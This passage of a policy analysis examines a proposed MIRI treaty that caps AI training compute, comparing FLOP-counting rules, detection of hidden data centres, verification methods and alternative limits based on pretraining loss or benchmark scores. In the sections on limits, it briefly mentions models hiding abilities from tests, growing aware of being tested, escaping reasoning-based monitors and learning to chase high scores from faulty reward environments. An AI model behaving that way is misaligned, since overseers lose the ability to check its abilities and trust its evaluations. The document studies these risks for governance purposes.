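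Casper and colleagues exempt resources that anyone can get for free, such as models with published parameters, to keep their rule practical. They reason that everyone already has the capabilities these resources provide. But in a treaty, this exemption would remove most of the rule's effect, since many open models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and could serve as teachers for new models.

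The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act don't count the teacher's training compute, although Casper and colleagues report that an earlier draft did. The guidelines do count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including samples the developer generates but doesn't train on. They exclude generated text that is publicly accessible because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

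A better solution for the MIRI draft would be to treat distillation from an existing model as a form of post-training. Under the draft, a company may spend only 10^23 FLOP on improving an existing model, but with approval it may spend up to 10^24 on a new model that learns from the old one's outputs. Applying the lower limit to both would close that gap without banning small student models. It would also match Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to lower a threshold tenfold for models made by reuse. However, inspectors couldn't always recognise text that another model had written.

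The choice would also be political. According to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026. China might see a rule that counted the teacher model's training compute as directed at its own companies, and the MIRI draft depends on agreement between the two countries.

### Tools and scaffolding

Developers can also improve scaffolding, the software around a model that might let it search the web, run programs, keep notes or check its work. Epoch AI notes that such tools heavily influence what a model can do once it is in use. A count of training FLOP misses the resulting gains because the model's parameters stay the same.

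It is unclear how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as a good tool does. Hooker's range of 5- to 20-fold covers a mixture of techniques, and Pistillo and Villalobos say that the experiments behind the current estimates weren't designed to measure savings in compute. A single figure would probably mean little anyway, because the benefit depends on the task. For example, a calculator makes a weak model much better at arithmetic but no better at translation.

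The MIRI draft addresses tools only through its restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues say that these must cover improvements in how models run as well as in how developers train them. Yet Article II's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a trained model's parameters. Software companies build tools for models every day, usually for harmless products. Negotiators would have to decide when such work becomes prohibited research. The draft's test is whether the work materially advances towards superintelligence, which gives an ordinary programmer little guidance.

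By reviewing permitted models, the technical body could find that a new way of prompting made an old model much better at a dangerous task, and it could then lower the thresholds. But a lower threshold would apply only to further training, so people could go on using the old model with the new prompts.

### The rules for counting

On the unsettled details of FLOP counting, MIRI refers to the work of Casper and colleagues and of Pistillo and Villalobos. Their proposals and the EU's guidelines differ on nearly every point that the draft leaves open:

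| Item | MIRI draft | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive fine-tunes | A limit for each run, but no rule for adding runs together | Count towards the total | Count, except for work that others released freely | Count once they exceed 15 percent of the original compute in total |
| Training of the teacher | No rule | Doesn't count | Counts, unless the teacher was freely available | Either the student is covered whenever its teacher is, or its threshold is ten times lower |
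| Generated training data | Apparently counts only if generated during the run | Counts, unless the data is public | Counts, unless the data was freely available | No separate rule |
| Merged models | No rule | The training of all the merged parameters counts | Counts, except for freely available models | No rule for merging; a lower threshold for enlarged models |
| Discarded runs | Large searches for training settings count | Exploratory research doesn't count | Count | No rule |
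| Low-precision arithmetic | The actual operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher | Every operation counts the same | No rule | No rule |

The differences can decide whether a project is legal. Suppose a company trains a student model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^23 to generate private training text with its own teacher model, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The total is apparently 8 × 10^23 under the MIRI draft, so the company may proceed with approval. Under the Commission's rules it is 1.1 × 10^24, just above the MIRI limit. Casper and colleagues would count 5.1 × 10^24.

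**Successive fine-tunes and merged models.** The draft limits training runs instead of models, and merging adds to this problem. A developer can combine several models by averaging their parameters, which involves no learning and may not count as a training run. The Commission requires developers to add up the compute behind all the merged parameters. Erben and colleagues were less strict and would have let a mixture of ten models count as one.

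A treaty could attach the total to the model, using a record of all the training since the agreement began that contributed to the model's parameters. A merged model would inherit the records of its parts, with shared ancestors counted once. Training from before the agreement would have to be excluded, or nobody could fine-tune an existing model that was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

**Discarded runs.** Developers try many versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, argues in its *Issue Brief* that abandoned versions shouldn't count toward the compute total because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It would also exclude calculations that a computer repeats only to save memory. Casper and colleagues reply that such exclusions let developers hide a substantial part of their work.

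The companies have a reasonable case for a law about the risks of a finished model, but a treaty has a practical reason to take the stricter view. An inspector who estimates compute from the hardware sees only that the chips were busy, and can't easily tell an abandoned version or a repeated calculation from useful training. If abandoned and repeated work both count, the inspector's figure and the developer's should roughly agree. However, an honest developer who makes mistakes then reaches the limit sooner.

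**Low-precision arithmetic.** The Commission and the MIRI draft both count the actual operations for numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so they give the same result. They differ only for longer formats, such as 32-bit numbers, which the MIRI draft counts double. Few developers still train mainly in these formats, so this difference matters less than the other choices.

**Training at several sites.** The MIRI draft defines a training run as a computational process, wherever the chips are, so moving part of a run elsewhere doesn't reduce its total compute. It is less clear when the work of separate organisations forms one process. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer for this reason, but they leave volunteer projects with many participants to more detailed standards. They would also count the compute used for a component that the same developer released freely in the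 six months or so before the project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and continue training it with the count reset to zero.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. With that tolerance, a run reported as 9 × 10^23 FLOP could use 1.17 × 10^24. A treaty would have to specify who bears the risk of such an error. If the developer does, it would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP to stay within a limit of 10^24.

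Casper and colleagues want regulators to revise the rules every three to six months. The EU has been slower. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and member governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The MIRI draft allows much faster changes, provided the United States and China agree to keep them.

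### The models that already exist

Better counting rules would do little about models that developers finished before the agreement. In mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and there are more now. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. Operators could use every technique described above on each of these models, and give each one up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training.

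For comparison, the EU counts a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The post-training limit thus lets a developer use as much compute to improve an already strong model as it takes to train a small general-purpose model from scratch.

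Scher and colleagues accept that their limits don't control what people do with existing models, so they say governments should stop before anyone has trained a dangerous one. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, they argue, a treaty would have to control inference too, which is more invasive. An inspector can check whether a data centre is training a new model without learning much about its customers. To check that nobody is using a model for prohibited research, the inspector may have to know what people ask it. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how complete that monitoring is. They warn that inference could become impossible to verify if models keep improving.

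They also rely on a physical difference between training and inference. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so inspectors could slow the connections and leave the chips usable only for running models. Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction because much of it consists of generating attempts, which is inference. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about training a model by having it play against itself.

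The reply was reasonable in August 2025, when the drafters judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. By late 2026 that judgement is much harder to defend. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The agents can't yet replace a research staff, but they can do a good part of its work, and the drafters themselves give automated AI research as an example of a capability that would require controls on inference.

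These results support the drafters' argument for stopping early, but count against signing their text unchanged. If governments adopted the draft now, a laboratory with a permitted data centre could run many copies of a strong model on AI research. The research would be illegal, but the FLOP limits would not prevent it, and inspectors who only looked for training might not notice. Article VII lets the technical body restrict how fast chips operate, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited uses, but the draft does not limit the total amount of inference.

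A treaty could begin with the strongest models, whose developers mostly keep the parameters private. These models run in large data centres that inspectors would already monitor, so governments could restrict research use or limit the number of copies without watching every user of every model. Those measures would deprive companies and scientists of some of the benefits that the draft tries to preserve. They also wouldn't cover open models, which anyone can run on 16 undeclared H100s. The best open models are only some months behind the closed ones, so each month of delay adds capability that no later agreement could withdraw.

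## How low can the limit go before violations cannot be detected?

Satellites can probably pick out an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, unless its owner goes to great lengths to conceal it. Smaller sites are much harder to find, yet one just under that size could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 300 times the MIRI draft's limit for a single run. Drafters who want a limit that other countries can check would therefore set it high, but better training methods lower the safe limit. As Scher and colleagues point out, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors have to watch.

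### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that as the limit falls, finding undeclared chips is the first task to become impossible.

A lower limit means more sites to monitor and higher costs, but known chips remain manageable because inspectors watch each one and can cut the power if every other check fails. New chips come from so few factories that a treaty body could track every chip or stop production. Inspectors searching for undeclared chips have no comparable list of sites or factories to start from. As the limit falls, the sites that could violate it look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors have more buildings to rule out.

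Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight earlier proposals and found that most of the attention went to known chips. Their own analysis covers only specialised AI chips, so it may make violations of low limits look easier to detect than they are. If methods improved until gaming computers could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find those computers too.

### What gives a data centre away

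Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is a good clue to a data centre's size. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the site's power, which it can relate to the site's compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images, alongside other methods, to check building permits and company announcements.

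The clue gets weaker as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, using an industry study's estimates of how many data centres exist:

| Site size (H100s) | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
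| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, since there are only about 500, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But a site that draws 0.1 megawatts uses no more electricity than many supermarkets or cold stores, and the United States has millions of businesses of that size. If a remote test wrongly flagged 1% of a million such buildings, inspectors would have to make 10,000 pointless visits.

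The evidence for putting the dividing line at 10,000 H100s is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source analysis, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real dividing line could be closer to 3,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Scher and colleagues similarly thought that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100s. They were unsure about sites of 1,000 and expected serious difficulty below 100.

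All these figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten say they haven't studied concealment enough to be more precise.

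### What an unseen site could train

The MIRI drafters assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 useful FLOP/s. At that speed, a site with 10,000 H100s takes about 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to the drafts' prohibitions.

| Limit (FLOP) | Drafts that prohibit training above it | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil; MIRI draft | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
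| 10^25 | PauseAI; Al Ramiah and colleagues | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | None | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | 32 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

A site that might escape detection could easily exceed any of the limits up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Uncertainty about how large a site must be to be detected hardly matters for the MIRI draft, since even 1,000 H100s would exceed its limit in less than two weeks. Only the prohibitions at 10^27 FLOP would force a violator to use a site large enough to find, or to keep a smaller one secret for years. If a site with 100,000 H100s can be concealed, a violator could secretly exceed that threshold too.

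The limits on computing speed in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal are closer to what outsiders can detect. They ban clusters above roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively, so outsiders could hope to see most violations. But they also require licenses for clusters above about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and an unlicensed cluster just over those thresholds could easily escape notice.

Better training methods would erode the advantage of a high limit by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model takes 10^27 FLOP today. A site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to train it. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same site would need about 130 days after two years. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the site would need about 12 days. A treaty body that lowered its limit to keep pace would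 soon reach a level that an undetected site could exceed.

In a year, the hidden site performs a little less computation than the largest training runs of 2025, which caused no catastrophe. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, about five months of progress would offset the difference, so a secret project using late-2026 methods could already surpass the 2025 runs. There is no experience with a project that combines this much compute with methods discovered in secret.

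### Following the chips

Investigators who can't find a small site from above may still notice that its chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

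Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres includes only large sites and covers 15 percent of the chips. A count of the chips has to be almost complete to rule out a hidden site. If the untraced chips are about as fast as H100s, finding 99.9 percent of the world's stock would still leave enough for two sites of 10,000 chips each. A million missing chips would be enough for a hundred such sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

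Unlike Epoch AI, governments can make owners report their chips, demand sales records from distributors, and question the technicians who build data centres. Under the MIRI draft, they would also move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into larger monitored facilities, where the owners could keep using them remotely. Once every legal cluster above the 16-chip limit is in a declared facility, any found elsewhere is illegal, so inspectors don't have to work out what it is used for.

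Tracking chip production would stop the hidden stock from growing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the supply of memory for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The MIRI draft would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's own chip industry complicates this plan, but Scher and colleagues still consider it feasible, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't currently produce leading AI chips.

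If tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock then shrinks as chips fail, but better methods could easily make up for the loss. A secret cluster that lost half its chips in five years would still become more capable if its methods improved by more than 15 percent a year.

The need for an initial search is a strong reason to act early. Scher and Thiergart report that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If detection depends on power, a site built five years from now could do about ten times as much training as one built today without being easier to detect.

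### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who know about a secret project can reveal it, however small the site. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful to foreign inspectors for sites of 10,000 H100s, somewhat useful for 1,000 and of no use for 100. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful even for sites of 16. They also expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such a strict agreement only if many people were already alarmed about AI.

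Baker, Kulp and colleagues are less sure in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. They favour whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because these need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

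Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project if it involves many people. If each member has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 98 percent with 200 members but only 18 percent with ten. A large company could therefore hardly train its next frontier model in secret. But a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, and a small team could manage it. Whistleblowing therefore also becomes less reliable as the limit falls, though perhaps more slowly than satellite detection does.

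AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide, comparing such a run to a plane trying to take off without the control tower noticing. The comparison is fair for companies that inspectors already know, but this kind of inspection doesn't help detect runs at data centres they don't know about.

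National intelligence services can look for those without the other country's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find intelligence hard to verify. A government that relied on a spy's report to justify sanctions or an attack might be unable to show its evidence to anyone else. This would be a serious problem under the MIRI draft, which requires credible evidence for such measures.

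Detection also depends heavily on who is hiding the chips. A private group has to hide from its own government, which can search buildings and read sales records. If the government runs the project, it controls the people who would search, and other countries have to rely on satellites, informants and any inspections they have negotiated. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

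### Confirming the compute of a declared run

Inspectors at a declared site have access to the chips, but they still have to confirm how much training the chips did. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources among the claims that verification should cover.

Baker and colleagues describe a method that combines two checks. The operator declares the site's work, including the code and data, and saves copies of the model at different stages of any training run. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen short stretches of the run on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator very probably did the computation it declared, and the inspectors can calculate the FLOP from the code. They then use power meters or other sensors to estimate how much work the whole site did. If the declared jobs add up to less than that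 total, the chips may also have done undeclared work.

The first check takes little computation. If inspectors divided a run of 10^24 FLOP into 3,000 stretches and repeated 30 of them, they would need 10^22 FLOP, or about 28 hours on 100 trusted H100s. If the operator had falsified a tenth of the record, 30 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of hitting a false stretch. Inspectors would still need tests for code and data that an operator had designed to pass such checks, and Baker and colleagues list these tests among the unsolved problems.

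The second check is too coarse for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a prohibited run could use only 0.3 percent of the site's annual computation. A 1 percent error in measuring the total could hide three such runs. Baker and colleagues warn that small-scale use could disappear in the sensors' margin of error. They designed their system for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit.

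More precise methods would record what the chips do instead of inferring it from their power use. Devices that both sides have examined could copy the data that passes between chips, or security features in the chips could keep a log for inspectors. Either method would have to protect trade secrets and military information, and most of the equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install special hardware. Baker and colleagues also think the problems look solvable, but expect determined operators could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

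The MIRI draft would station inspectors at declared sites and require operators to switch off any chips that the inspectors couldn't confirm were doing only permitted work. This makes the limit enforceable at known sites with present technology, but people would lose the use of existing models that run on those chips, which the drafters want to avoid.

### Should the legal limit stop where detection stops?

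Negotiators have sometimes left an activity legal because they couldn't detect it. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which for this reason didn't prohibit underground nuclear tests. The same approach to AI would put the limit at roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount that a site just below the satellite detection limit could perform in a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) supports this reasoning, suggesting that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

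The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit of 16 chips, which it acknowledges will be hard to monitor. A rule that inspectors can't fully enforce is still useful. Most companies obey the law even when nobody is watching, and a violator who has to stay hidden can't recruit openly, rent chips from a cloud company or build a site as large as those of the leading laboratories. Raising the limit to the size satellites can detect would let anyone openly run clusters that only a determined violator could run under the draft.

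But a low limit also increases the reward for cheating. If other countries keep each training run below 10^24 FLOP, a government with a hidden site of 10,000 H100s could use 300 times that much compute in a year. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, it could use about three times the limit. Each side would know how much the other could gain by cheating, which makes the lower limit harder to agree on and more likely to break down once in force.

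The incentive to cheat is weaker at the start of a treaty, because a year of secret training with existing methods would probably produce nothing much better than current frontier models, which the other parties could keep using. Cheating gives a dangerous advantage if the secret project also finds better methods, and a research team can be much smaller and harder to notice than a data centre.

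## Could a treaty limit something closer to capability instead?

A treaty could limit several quantities that are closer to capability than training compute, but each is measurable only later, harder for a foreign inspector to check, or easier to distort. The main candidates are a model's pretraining loss, its score on a set of benchmarks, its results in tests for dangerous abilities, and the share of a company's computing that goes to AI research. None could replace compute on its own. They would work better alongside it, with the treaty using compute to determine which training runs may start and tests to determine which may continue.

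The case for limiting something other than compute grew stronger in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because better methods now contribute more to capability than compute does. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed most of these models, since they used less than a tenth of that amount. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would presumably have stopped them, though Anthropic gave no exact totals. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it has campaigned since June for legal duties to begin at 10^25 FLOP.

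A good limit applies to a quantity that regulators can know before training ends and that outsiders can check. The quantity also has to track dangerous capability, and keep tracking it once developers have a reason to distort it. Many measures don't meet this last requirement, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

| Limit on | Known before training ends? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track dangerous capability? | Does it survive as a target? |
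|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Yes, at declared sites | Loosely, and less well each year | Partly; developers turn to better methods and distillation |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Yes, with the model and a shared text sample | Partly; it leaves out reinforcement learning | Poorly; raising it costs little |
| Benchmark index | Only by testing unfinished versions | Yes, with the model | Better, but only for general ability | Fairly well for commercial products |
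| Tests for dangerous abilities | Only by testing unfinished versions | Only with deep access | Best in principle | Poorly, if the developer or the model hides an ability |
| Share of compute spent on research | Yes, continuously | Only with detailed records | It limits the speed of progress, not the level | Partly; companies can relabel their work |

### A limit on pretraining loss

In his November 2026 post, Pachocki proposed that leading developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

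OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, expressed as a number of equally likely options. On OpenAI's sample of code, GPT-4 has a log-perplexity of about 0.91, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity is about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the unreleased model.

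Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He says he doesn't know what these capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

If loss keeps falling at the rate METR measured for 2026, 0.156 per year, OpenAI could go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 per year, reaching 0.70 would take about one and a half years and reaching 0.68 about two and a half. At the faster rate, governments would have until early 2027 to agree on a limit of 0.70.

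The main advantage of a treaty limit on loss is that loss reflects improvements in training methods. Suppose a discovery let a developer use 10^24 FLOP to reach the loss of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. A limit on loss would stop the smaller run, which a compute limit would permit. Loss also summarises broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models have solved every question in a benchmark. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, early enough to stop training at the halfway point.

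*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: companies' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to the tests that developers act on, it leaves out progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky added, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Choosing a loss limit of 0.7 would therefore take about as much judgement as choosing a compute limit of 10^24 FLOP.

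The comparison problem is the easiest to solve. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the two companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.76, for a total of 190. If another company's software splits the same passage into 350 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, its total is also 190, but its average is only 0.54. Only the second model would seem to have passed a limit of 0.7. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage gives both models the same score. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment was easy and that they weren't making a specific proposal yet. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a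 shared test set.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made the idea of limits company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They mention perplexity as a possible standard but give no number. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a statement of principle, but an inspector couldn't enforce either principle as written.

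### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He values loss as a research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

**Loss leaves out reinforcement learning.** Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score (Anthropic's version) |
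|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

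**Developers can easily raise a model's loss without making it much less useful.** They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use a data format that doesn't match the test text. After reinforcement learning, the model could be just as useful despite its higher loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they would have no reason to object. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z, because it gives that text a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable.

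An auditor would notice a missing letter. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a developer may have a legitimate reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to recover abilities that the developer has obscured. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already have both the code and the data. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though he agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it on a known dataset. A secret test set would make such sabotage harder.

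**A limit on loss could push developers towards riskier training.** If the limit covered only pre-training, developers could take smaller base models and put them through much more reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into that stage. Kaplan considers this dangerous because Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended task.

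Kaplan's evidence, which he calls preliminary, is a comparison of four models in an automated audit, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. Because the four models entered post-training together, the comparison suggests that a stronger base model behaves better after similar further training, which is only half of his claim. To show that a loss limit would be harmful, Anthropic would also have to compare a small base model given a lot of reinforcement learning with a large one given little.

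Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pre-training creates its own danger by making models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning gets less information. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. That may be true, but even a better monitor can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote down.

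Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much people are still involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. He also connects these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

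### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

Models whose parameters are public make it possible to estimate how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a simple formula:

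index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the improvement over time among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points per year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points per year in the same period, so about 52 percent of the progress (with an interval of 35 to 75 percent) would have continued at constant loss.

The result suggests that a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov cautions that this finding may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because developers under a loss limit would move people and chips to the unrestricted stages, whereas developers of open models divided their effort between pre-training and later stages. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models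 into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them in large runs. A thief could take those methods, and a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. Lorica reports that Kaplan raised the same problem. Other limits have a similar weakness, since a company that moves chips from research to customer service can move them back. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows, and because a first standard could be improved later. They would prefer a loss limit that also restricted research on pre-training methods.

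Their defence suits a voluntary agreement to slow down, which can be useful even if incomplete. A treaty against superintelligence has to prevent it permanently, and halving the rate of progress only doubles the time before it is built.

### A limit on benchmark scores

Epoch AI's index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning, so it avoids Kaplan's first objection to loss. A treaty could, for example, ban any model that scores above 205 points. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the index. If scores kept rising at the 16.6 points per year that Epoch AI estimated for the frontier, a model would reach 205 13 or 14 months later, around the start of 2028.

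The treaty would first have to name one version of the index. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version, while Epoch AI gave it 174, a difference equal to about four months of progress. Anthropic tests its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so a company's choice of settings could decide whether a model is legal. The treaty would therefore also have to specify how long a model may reason during testing, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use.

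Capability scores also have measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If scores near 205 were equally uncertain, a model measured at 201 might really be at the limit. A cautious treaty would apply the limit to the top of a model's range, which would in effect lower the limit by about four points, or three months of progress.

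Once a model answers nearly every question in the existing benchmarks, the index can't distinguish a score of 205 from one of 230. Test writers would have to produce harder questions before such models arrived, keep them secret, and connect them to the old scale so that 205 still meant the same thing.

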